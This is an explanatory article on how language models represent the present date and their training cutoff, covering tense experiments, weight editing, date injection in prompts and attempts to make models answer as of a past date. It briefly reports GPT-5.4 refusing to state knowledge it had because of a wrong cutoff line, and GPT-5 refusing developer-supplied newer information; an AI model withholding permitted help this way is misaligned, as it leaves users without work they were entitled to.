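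Later training stages shift a model's knowledge toward more recent dates. Developers often finish pre-training on a smaller, higher-quality and sometimes newer collection of text. When Ai2's OLMo 2 models moved to this second stage, the year implied by their use of tense rose from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024. Post-training can also add newer material, including conversations that mention recent events. A model may therefore know a little about months that its main training text barely covers.

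Even if developers removed every outdated page, the training text would still cover recent months thinly, because people keep writing about an event for years. An election in March produces news reports in March, but the court cases, academic papers, biographies and passing mentions come later. Suppose that 20% of everything people will ever write about an event appears within a month, 50% within a year and 80% within three years. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. A model whose training text ends in June 2026 would then have 80% of the eventual text about events in June 2023, 50% for June 2025 and at most 20% for June 2026.

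OLMo 2's training data are consistent with this. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appears in the phrase "In [year]". Although the data run to 2023, the most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. The count doesn't separate pages written in 2008 from later pages about 2008, so old copies may account for part of the pattern.

Older text can also outweigh a newer fact that a model has learned. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Bình Dương, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City, but decades of addresses list it as a separate province. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models and found at least 20 that knew about the reform. But when asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. When the question included a date after the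 reform, that share rose to as much as 100%.

### Asking a model for its cutoff

Unless the developer has taught a model its cutoff or put the date in the prompt, the model has to guess, and it guesses too early because its training text contains little about the last months before the cutoff. An earlier year such as 2022 appears in news reports, anniversary pieces and histories, but those last months appear only in the first reports. They look much like the future, which people also mention occasionally. A model that placed its cutoff where its knowledge becomes sparse would therefore choose a date well before the real one.

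LLMLagBench includes 23 models whose developers had published a cutoff. When asked for their cutoff, 17 of these models gave a date earlier than the published one, six gave the same date, and none gave a later one. The exact matches include several Llama models, and may mean that the developer supplied the date to the model.

Thin coverage probably doesn't explain the largest errors. GPT-OSS-120B gave its training cutoff as September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI gives and two years before the model's measured change point. September 2021 was also the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT. By 2024 many web pages repeated that date, so the newer model had probably learned it as the usual answer to this question. The language models described in a new model's training data are also always older ones, which is another reason its guess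 may be too early.

Some models may also know about events after the cutoff date they give. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, replied that there was no public record of such a meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. Officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November.

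This looks like knowledge from after the cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm it. The press was already discussing a possible November visit in October 2023, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. Its answer first described the meeting as planned and then reported that it had taken place. If the model knew only about the plan, its answer was premature closure that happened to be correct.

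The case also affects how to read GPT-4o's row in the table, where all three dates agree on October 2023. That agreement may not show that the model knows its own cutoff. It refused 99% of the questions about later events, so the change point may mark where OpenAI trained it to stop answering rather than where its knowledge stops. Pęzik and colleagues report refusal rates next to the scores for this reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend that anyone testing forecasts leave a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff and treat the release date as the only firm upper limit on what the weights contain.

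### How confidence should fall

Since knowledge thins out gradually, a model should become less confident before it reaches its stated cutoff. This matters most when the model has no record of something happening. Suppose a minister has a 10% chance of leaving office in a given three-month period. Call this chance p, and let d be the chance that the model would know about the departure if it had happened. If the model knows of no departure, the probability that the minister left anyway is

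p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

For a period two years before the cutoff, d might be 95%, and the result is about 0.6%, so the model can safely say that the minister stayed. For the last three months before the cutoff, d might be 30%, and the result is about 7%, not far below the model's 10% estimate with no information. These values of d are guesses, and they should differ by subject. The resignation of an American president would reach the training text within hours, while a change of mayor in a small Vietnamese town might take a year to leave much trace.

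The first round of the Portuguese election took place at most two weeks before the end of Claude Fable 5's training text. That text may include months of polls but only a few days of results, so the model should be less confident about who reached the run-off than about who won the previous election in 2021, even though both events came before its cutoff.

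## What year does a model take it to be?

A chatbot asked what year it is will usually name one, even if it doesn't have the date. Its verb tenses also imply a year. A model that continues "In 2024 there" with "was" treats 2024 as past, while one that continues with "will" treats it as future. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the stated and implied years in the same models. They found that the two often agree at the end of training, but that changing one usually doesn't change the other.

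### The year at which the verbs switch

To find the tense-implied year, the researchers put each year of a long range into the prompt "In [year] there" and record the probability of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the same verb for both, as in "In 2027 there is an election". The tense-implied year is the first year y for which

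P(was or were, given y) < P(is, are or will, given y).

These probabilities are invented to show how the rule works:

| Prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 71% | 22% |
| In 2022 there | 58% | 35% |
| In 2023 there | 44% | 49% |
| In 2024 there | 21% | 72% |

The tense-implied year here is 2023, the first row in which the right-hand figure is larger. Only the first switch counts, so the result would still be 2023 if the past tense came out ahead again in 2030.

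The main results come from 13 base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. In each model, the five words received more than 90% of the probability on average between 1950 and 2050, so ignoring other words loses little. The tense-implied year missed the end of the pre-training data by 0.85 years on average, a much smaller error than the perplexity method's.

That average makes the tense method look somewhat better than it is, because the 13 cutoffs fall in only two years, five in 2020 and eight in 2023. Guessing 2023 for every model would give an average error of 1.15 years, not much worse than the method's 0.85. But the method also separated the two groups, which a fixed guess can't do. The older models switched tense at 2019 or 2020, and the newer ones somewhere from 2021 to 2024. Most of the wrong estimates were too early, as one would expect if there is little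 text about the last months before a cutoff.

Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 accounted for more than half of the remaining error. It switched at January 2029, five years after its data ended.

The tense-implied year seems to come directly from the wording of the training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs follow the exact phrase "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo 2's pre-training data. The switch from past to future tense falls at 2020 in the first stage of the data and at 2024 in the second. The OLMo 2 models' tense-implied years rose similarly between the two stages. A model can therefore acquire a tense-implied year just by learning that people write "In 2015 there was" and "In 2030 there will".

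### The year a model states

To find the stated year, the researchers use ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" They take the model's most likely answer to each, average the ten years and round the result. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so the researchers give them sentences to finish, such as "Today, the year is".

Before post-training, OLMo 2 did not produce a consistent year. The 1-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and the year it gave had a probability of about 6% on average. The 7-billion model's answers averaged 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, both models gave 2023 for every prompt, with an average probability of 60% for the smaller model and 52.5% for the larger. Later stages of post-training changed little.

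Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, or because the fine-tuning data mentions years, most often 2023. To separate the two explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion model again on altered data. In one version, they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, with a probability of 19%, while a model fine-tuned on the full data answered 2023, with a probability of 47.5%. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but not to make them 2023.

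Eight other versions kept all the examples but shifted every year in them by a fixed amount, ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The year each model gave shifted by the same amount as its data, to within a year. The model whose data was shifted 200 years forward gave the current year as 2223.

So OLMo 2's stated year mostly reflects its fine-tuning examples. If that holds for other models, a developer who fine-tunes a model in 2026 on conversations from 2023 may teach it to answer "2023", however recent its pre-training text is.

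### Swapping and switching off internal states

Two matching years could still come from different processes inside the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the token's internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers can alter these numbers while the model runs and see how this affects the output.

In the first kind of experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues swapped parts of these states between sentences. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 processes "In 1950, there" and "In 2040, there". The researchers copy part of the state at "2040" into the corresponding place in the first sentence. If that part carries the information that determines tense, the model should continue the 1950 sentence with a present or future verb.

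They found that swapping a single direction in the state, which amounts to one number computed from the whole list, was enough to do this in layers 4 to 22. Swapping a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share of pairs where both sentences called for the same tense anyway. Swapping in the state from a phrase such as "In summary there" also mostly failed.

The number 1945 in the arithmetic prompt "7 * 8 + 1945 is" is not a year, but swapping in its state at several early layers still controlled tense in more than 90% of cases. In the late layers the effect disappeared. The early layers apparently encode that a number looks like a year, and only later layers encode whether the sentence uses it as one.

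In the second kind of experiment, the researchers switched off part of the model's computation at one token, across five layers at a time. This affected tense most in the early layers at the year and in the late layers at the last word. Models show a similar pattern when they recall facts about named things, so they may link "1950" to the past tense in much the same way they link "Eiffel Tower" to Paris.

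The stated year showed no such pattern. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", with ten variants of each. Switching off computation had the largest effect in different places depending on the wording. The most influential token was often the first one, even when it had nothing to do with time. They conclude that the stated year lacks a consistent mechanism.

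That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Unlike "In 1950 there", the question "What is the current year?" contains no year for the model to look up, so the stated year could hardly depend on a year token in the question. The swapping experiment also covered only tense. A shared process for the stated year might exist in a form these tests would miss.

### Changing one year without the other

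Attempts to change the two years give better evidence that they are separate. Van Adrichem and colleagues did most of this work on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using every year from 1900 to 2250 as a target.

The simplest method is a system prompt that reads "The current year is [target year]". With this prompt, a model that had ordinary fine-tuning stated the right year for 50.7% of the targets. A second version, fine-tuned with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" so that it could learn to use such a line, stated the right year for 94.6% and was off by 0.45 years on average, but its tense-implied year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases. The tense-implied year of both versions stayed between 2019 and 2030, whatever year the prompt gave.

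The team also tried weight editing, which directly changes selected weights to alter a particular association. One edit changed how the model completes "The current year is". Another changed which verbs the model associates with which years, using phrases such as "In 1990 she".

Each cell gives the year the model states, followed by the year implied by its verb tenses. The prompt column shows the version fine-tuned with a dated system prompt, and the shifted-data column shows the models fine-tuned on examples whose years were shifted.

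| Target year | Prompt | Shifted data | Edit to stated year | Edit to tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
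| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

In the two editing columns, each edit moved the year it targeted and left the other at about the end of the training data.

The 1.7% figure may understate how well prompting works in practice. Hardly anyone needs a model to believe that it is 1900 or 2250. A real system prompt usually gives a date a year or two after the model's data end, and the closest target in the table, 2029, is the only target where prompting moved the tense-implied year all the way. Fine-tuning on shifted data also worked better forwards than backwards. The paper describes the tense-implied year as falling back to near 2020 for targets beyond 2041, but it reached 2050 for the 2058 target. Pre-training text contains a huge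 number of sentences like "In 2005 there was" and very few about 2050, so a forward shift may have less pre-training to counteract.

However, the switch year can look right while many of the verbs are wrong. The paper has a second measure that covers every year from 1900 to 2250. The correct tense is past for years before the target, and present or future from the target onwards. If p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct tense for year y, and n is the number of years, the score is

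score = −(sum of log p_y over all years) ÷ n.

A perfect model scores 0, and one that splits its probability evenly between the tenses scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The model prompted with 2029 scored 0.91, worse than an even split, even though it switched tense in exactly the right year. The model with data shifted to 2058 scored 1.52, which means it typically gave the correct tense a probability of about 22%. It first switched at 2050, so it must have given the past tense more probability before then. Its worst errors were probably in later years, where it seems to have gone back to "was". The edits to tense scored between 0 and 0.10 and were the only method that cleanly separated past from future.

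The paper reports the two edits separately and doesn't combine the tense edit with a dated system prompt. That combination might well bring both years to the target, so the results don't show that the years can't be updated together.

### Larger models

Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on nine newer models from two open-weight families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

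| Model | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model is the exception, with a tense-implied year that matched the prompt more than half the time. But size doesn't predict the results well. The 4-billion and 9-billion Qwen models did worse than the 2-billion one, and the largest Gemma did worse than two smaller ones.

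Some of the low scores may come from how the paper scores answers. A tense-implied year that is one year off counts as a failure, the same as one 200 years off. The stated year is an average, so a single stray answer can shift it enough to fail. Suppose a model is told that the year is 2100. If it answers 2100 nine times and 2024 once, the average is 2092 and the model fails. That could be why Gemma 3 27B matched only 29.6% of the stated years.

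All of these results also depend on one short sentence about the year, and wording can matter. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found that models were much worse at keeping later knowledge out of their answers when told to assume a past date than when explicitly told to use only information from before it. A fuller instruction might shift a model's verbs further than "The current year is 2029" does. The tense test, like the perplexity method, needs a model's word probabilities, so these results don't cover the frontier models of late 2026.

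### From years to real events

Van Adrichem and colleagues don't show that the year implied by a model's verb tenses affects whether it treats events as past or future in ordinary conversation, and one of their own checks counts against a simple link. If there were such a link, a model might describe recent events as still to come when its tense-implied year is too early, or report pending events as finished when that year is too late.

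That check used a named event in place of the year, as in "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there". The 29 events ran from 2010 to 2028, and the OLMo 2 models' data end in 2023. The past tense was the most likely even for events that were still in the future, and its lead was larger after fine-tuning. If the models had worked out each event's date and applied the same rule, the verbs should have changed to present or future for events after 2023.

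This looks like a small case of premature closure, but the prompt may exaggerate it. "During the Olympics, there" naturally opens an account of something that has happened, whichever Olympics it is. A fairer test would be to ask the model directly whether the Los Angeles Games have taken place. Still, a model can place 2028 in the future and then use the past tense for an event in that year.

The models' factual answers implied yet another year. The researchers asked for the most recent case of 18 recurring things, such as the latest Winter Olympics or British prime minister. The base models gave an answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and an invalid one for 15%. After fine-tuning, the models refused to answer more than half of the questions. A base model whose use of tense implies 2023 can still name the prime minister from several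 years earlier.

Researchers could now test this by using weight editing to move a model's tense-implied year by two years in either direction and counting how often it then reports pending events as finished. They could instead adjust tense directly while the model writes whole sentences, the kind of control that *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) studies. If the number of errors didn't change, the tense-implied year would be a good way to estimate training cutoffs but of little use for preventing mistakes.

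### A map of the years with no "today"

Other research suggests that models have a fairly good internal map of the years. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, studied the internal states of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, as it read the names of nearly 30,000 songs, films and books. The release dates lay along a smooth curve. When Modell moved the model's internal state for a work towards another point on the curve, the model became more likely to give a release year near that point's year. The effect depended on the layer and had disappeared by layer 20. The model therefore uses this map when it answers, at least for release dates.

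Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such curves come from. Texts that mention 1985 often mention 1986 too, and seldom 1850. Suppose that how often two years appear together depends only on the gap between them:

P(i and j together) = P(i) × P(j) × C(gap between i and j),

where P(i) is how often year i appears and C is some function of the gap. Karkada and colleagues prove that simple word models trained on such text will arrange the years along a smooth curve, and they find matching shapes in large language models. In the simple models, a similar arrangement of the months survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also carry information about the time of year.

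Van Adrichem and colleagues cite this robustness as consistent with the tense-implied year being hard to change by prompting. The connection is loose, since an orderly map of the years is different from the point on it where the verbs switch tense. If only the gaps between years matter, as in the formula, nothing on the curve marks the present, and the model has to get that from something else, such as the verbs people use with each year.

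Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for a present in a different way. They asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years are, for every pair between 1525 and 2524. People tend to find distant years harder to tell apart than recent ones, and the larger models gave similar ratings. Li and colleagues describe this with a distance that depends on a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, it is

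d(i, j) = | log |R − i| − log |R − j| |.

With R = 2025, the distance between 2015 and 2020 is 0.69, while the distance between 1615 and 1620 is only 0.01.

Li and colleagues report a reference point of about 2025, but they chose that value in advance for their formula. When they estimated it from the ratings, they got a fairly clear year for only five models: 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024. The 2010 estimate was for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, while the 8-billion version had a tense-implied year of 2022 in van Adrichem and colleagues' test. Similarity ratings therefore don't reliably show what year a model takes as the present either.

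*Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found a path through much longer periods in models' internal states. Pushing those states towards Old, Middle or Early Modern English produced text with matching vocabulary and ideas. But these steps are centuries long, too coarse to tell this year from last year. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models usually represent years in a cleaner order than months or days. This is a problem for pending events, because whether one is over often depends on the month.

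### Does a model register that a fact is old?

A model also has to connect facts with years. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) traced part of this ability to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. They switched off two heads in the chat version of Llama 2 7B and asked questions such as who was president in a given year. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 29.7% to 25.6%, while for facts that don't change it barely moved. The heads help with dated facts, but the model kept most of its ability without them.

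Models may also keep a trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) taught a small Llama model about made-up names in six successive stages. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a property off a model's internal states. The probe could distinguish names learned in the first stage from those learned in the last with about 90% accuracy. After further fine-tuning, the model could report a name's stage about 80% of the time. This trace could help a model judge which information is newer only where later training stages contain more recent text. If a developer mixes pages from 2005 and 2022 together, the order in which the model learned them doesn't show which is newer.

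Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, looked for a sign that a fact has changed since training. They asked six models about 1,342 facts with changing answers, such as who coaches a team or leads a government. Their probe scored a changed fact higher than an unchanged one 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Standard methods that rely on the model's uncertainty or on signs of a wrong answer averaged between 49% and 57%, which suggests that a model can be confident in an outdated answer.

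The probe probably picks up signs that a change was likely, such as frequent turnover in the post, because the weights can't contain news of a change that happened after training. Elbadry and colleagues interpret the signal as competition between several possible holders of the post. They also asked pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about posts that had changed hands between the two cutoffs. The probe's score was almost always higher for the model with the earlier cutoff. This suggests that the signal depends on what each model learned in training, though the year in the question may contribute, since the same year can fall after one model's cutoff and before the other's.

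The models seem to make little use of this signal. When Elbadry and colleagues removed it from Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed, and fewer than 10% changed in two other models. A developer could still read the signal and use it to trigger a search or a warning that the answer may be out of date.

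## What does telling a model the date change?

The usual way to give a model the present date is date injection, in which software writes the date into the text the model receives before the user's message. This supplies N but does not change the weights. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, date injection changed the stated year but hardly moved the tense-implied year.

### The lines developers add

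Meta's example prompt for Llama 3.1 begins with "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024". OpenAI's published format for its open-weight gpt-oss models has similar lines, "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06" and "Current date: 2025-06-28". The two lines give the model C and N.

Like the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's prompts for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 use a single sentence containing both the cutoff and the current date to have the model answer as someone from its cutoff month "talking to someone from" the current date. The cutoff is January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6.

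Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers using Gemini 3 Flash to tell the model that it must follow the provided current time when it writes search queries, and to add "Remember it is 2026 this year." An earlier version of that line gave the year as 2025. The instruction assumes that the prompt already contains the current time, which suggests that the model sometimes ignored it. If someone asks for the best phone to buy now, a model that ignores the date may search for "best phones 2024" and find reviews that only answer the question for 2024.

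Developers also have a reason to include the cutoff. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a member of OpenAI's team says the company added a cutoff sentence to every GPT-4o mini prompt, even for developers who hadn't asked for it, because the model was more likely to get events of the last year wrong without it. The post includes no figures.

### What a model can work out from the date

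Suppose a model's cutoff is the end of January 2026 and its prompt gives the date as 5 December 2026. The model can calculate that about ten months have passed. If it knows that the US midterm elections were due on 3 November, it can infer that the vote took place 32 days ago, and it can put "November 2026" in a search for the results.

Each of these steps needs something besides the current date. Subtraction is easy to get wrong, and Google recommends letting Gemini run code for any arithmetic. The model also has to recall the election date correctly. Then it has to judge whether the event happened on schedule, which is nearly certain for an American election and much less so for a rocket launch.

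### When the date is missing or wrong

Developers who build on Anthropic's API have to supply the date themselves, which is easy to forget. A user of Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Gemini models, uploaded a picture of a log containing a 2026 date. raoul reports in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* that the model treated the date as a bug in the log. Someone replied with the suggestion to put today's date in the prompt.

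In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents*, a user of the coding assistant Cursor reports that it put a wrong date on web pages and in a changelog, the file that records when a program changed. Errors like this are worse than a wrong answer in a chat because they stay in the files for other people and models to read.

A date typed in by hand eventually becomes false. "Remember it is 2025 this year" was wrong from 1 January 2026. Google has updated its advice, but any developer who copied the old line has to correct it separately, and the new line will be wrong in less than a month. If a product with an outdated line also supplies the real date, the model receives two conflicting years.

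Software can also insert the wrong day. In August 2026 a developer in Bogotá reported this with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*. UTC, the international reference time, is five hours ahead of Bogotá. At 10:39 in the evening on Thursday 13 August, the developer's prompt gave the correct local date and time, and the model repeated the date. The developer then attached OpenAI's search tool, which added the UTC date, Friday 14 August, to the input as the current date. The model now answered "Friday", although it hadn't run a search.

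The developer tried seven fixes, such as labelling the local date as authoritative and giving the tool the user's time zone, and none of them worked. In the developer's product, the model had put the next day's date in plan titles and reminders. Even a one-day error can cause premature closure. On that Thursday evening, for example, the model could have described a football match as yesterday's while it was still being played.

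### Conversations that outlast their date

OpenAI's software for gpt-oss fills the date line from a setting called "conversation_start_date", which gives the day the conversation began. If someone starts a chat on Friday about a visa application due on Monday, and returns on Tuesday for help with the last page, the line will still give Friday's date unless the product updates it. The model will then help with the page without mentioning that the deadline has passed.

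Apart from the date, a conversation may contain no sign of how much time has passed between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model as being in "temporal isolation" between messages because it receives the user's words but no information about how long the user took to send them. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) studies how models adapt their replies when the date changes during a pause and nobody mentions it. It also describes an earlier test, TIMEBench, in which deadlines expire while the conversation is idle.

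AI companies save the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuse it as long as that text stays identical. The date usually appears near the top, so updating it each day means recomputing everything after it. A developer complains in *TO OPENAI* that a date line in GPT-5's prompt would invalidate everyone's saved computation at midnight UTC, and suggests attaching the time to the latest message instead. That would also solve the visa problem.

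### A wrong cutoff line

According to dmarkin, in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the built-in prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. OpenAI's documentation gave 31 August 2025. The model cited the prompt and would not "state reliably" facts from after June 2024, but another user got news up to June 2025 from it without a search. Someone who replied in the thread reproduced the error and promised to raise it with the team.

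Someone may have copied the line from an older model's prompt, since OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for gpt-oss, but nobody in the thread confirms this. The line kept GPT-5.4 from using about a year of knowledge that it had. Moving GPT-4o's stated cutoff by one month also changed its answer about whether Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in 2023.

A prompt that states too late a cutoff would cause a different error. If GPT-5.4's prompt had given its cutoff as December 2025, the model might have treated having no record of a resignation that autumn as evidence that the minister was still in office.

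Even a correct cutoff line can have side effects. *TO OPENAI* also complains that GPT-5's cutoff line made the model refuse newer information that developers had supplied through documents or tools. The post gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

### Tests that change overnight

Injected dates also make it harder to test a model. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes a test for a scheduling assistant. The prompt contained search results from a particular day, and the model had to pick the next suitable date, so the test made sense only if the model's current date stayed fixed at that day.

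The developer told four models to "Behave as though today's date is 2026-02-06" and asked them for the date. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave 12 February, the date in OpenAI's message, and explained that this message took priority over the developer's. That is a reasonable way to resolve two conflicting instructions, but it ruins the test, which was meant to measure scheduling. The post reports one answer per model, so it doesn't show how reliably each one follows the developer's date.

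The same problem affects open-weight models. In *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?*, posted on Hugging Face, a site that hosts these models, chrisjcundy points out that the standard function for preparing a prompt adds the current date, so the model's output can depend on the day somebody runs it. With these models, the developer can at least bypass the function and write the prompt by hand.

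A fixed date is essential for questions about pending events because their answers can change. The answer to "Has the trial ended?" may be "no" in February and "yes" in June. If the date in the prompt advances but the answer key stays the same, a model that reasons correctly will score worse every month.

### Can a prompt move the present backwards?

Telling a model that time has passed gives it a fact it lacked. Answering as if it were 2018 is harder, because the model has to leave out what it learned about later years. Financial researchers often want this because they test trading strategies on past prices, and a model that remembers which shares went up will seem better at investing than it is. A typical prompt, reproduced in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), gives the model data up to a date and adds "do not use any knowledge about events after" that date. This may not work.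 Google Cloud warns developers that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, Gemini 3 "may revert to its training data".

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such prompted cutoffs with three sets of questions:

- The factual set has 675 questions whose answers changed at a known time, such as who the US president is. With a cutoff in 2022, the right answer is Joe Biden.
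- The semantic set has 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock.
- The counterfactual set has 689 questions about things that a later event altered. With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, because nobody yet knew of the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

The prompts told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it had learned nothing later. On the factual and counterfactual sets, the model chose between the old answer and the modern one, and it succeeded if the prompt made it switch. The success rates, averaged over two prompts and three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1), were 82.5% on the factual set, 70.0% on the semantic set and 19.2% on the counterfactual set.

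The semantic result is weaker than it looks. Gao and colleagues used another model to measure the similarity, sim, between each definition and the old and new meanings of the word. For a definition d, let

s(d) = sim(d, old) ÷ [sim(d, old) + sim(d, new)].

The model succeeds if s is higher with the cutoff prompt than without it, so even a slight movement towards the old meaning counts. A model that only reworded its modern definition of TikTok might pass about half the time by chance.

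Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on the counterfactual questions. The table shows results for the first of the two prompts.

| Model | Reasons at length | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |

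A direct question about the president makes it obvious which fact to leave out. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so a model has to detect that its first answer, 2021, depends on an event after the cutoff. Reasoning gives it a chance to do so.

The counterfactual answers also treat plans as outcomes. One question, posed as if in 2015, is whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the UK in 2021, and the expected answer is "Yes". But by the end of 2015 the British government had promised a referendum on leaving the EU, so a careful person would have given a probability. A model can do well on this set by assuming that everything goes to plan, which is one of the assumptions behind premature closure, so a high score doesn't show that the model would handle a pending event well.

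### Having the model state its cutoff first

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on these prompts by having the model write a sentence or two before its answer. In Self-Recall, the model writes its cutoff and the restriction that follows from it. In Question-Recall, it writes a short overview of relevant facts with their years. They also combined the two and compared all of these with the instruction to think step by step.

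The table gives results for the counterfactual set, where a model chooses from four options and succeeds only if it picks the answer that was right at the cutoff.

| Model | Basic cutoff prompt | Step by step | Self-Recall | Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

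Adding one sentence about the cutoff helped all three models. On the factual set, the combined prompt raised Llama's score from 68.1% to 80.3% and GPT-4o's from 64.7% to 74.3%, but gpt-oss's score fell slightly, from 80.7% to 78.8%.

GPT-4o scored 50.5% with the basic prompt in Asai and colleagues' test, but 14.4% with nearly the same prompt in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Asai and colleagues offered four options instead of two and dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff. These differences between the tests apparently affect scores more than the new prompts, which raised GPT-4o's score by at most 16 points. Some of the answers in Asai and colleagues' question set are also doubtful. For a 2010 cutoff, the set lists Morocco as the host of the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, but African football's governing body didn't choose Morocco until January 2011.

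Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step halved its score, which seems to conflict with the good results of reasoning models. Asai and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps brings up facts from after the cutoff, which influence the answer. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 were trained to check and revise their reasoning, while GPT-4o was only prompted to reason.

In one sample output, the model plainly used a fact from after the cutoff it was given, yet the answer counts as a success. The question was whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. The model's step-by-step answer began with the June 2021 vote that made Bitcoin legal tender, then said the model had no information about events after 2020, and concluded "No". Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

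They also built a test with 900 historical events from the 13th century onwards, and asked Llama 3.3 whether each had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The average success rate rose from 72.0% with the basic prompt to 89.5% with the combined one. But the right answer was always "No", because the test has no questions about events before the cutoff. It therefore can't distinguish a model that places events correctly from one that has become more likely to answer "No" to everything. Ma and Miyao's prompts caused that kind of overcorrection with the unfinished gazebo.

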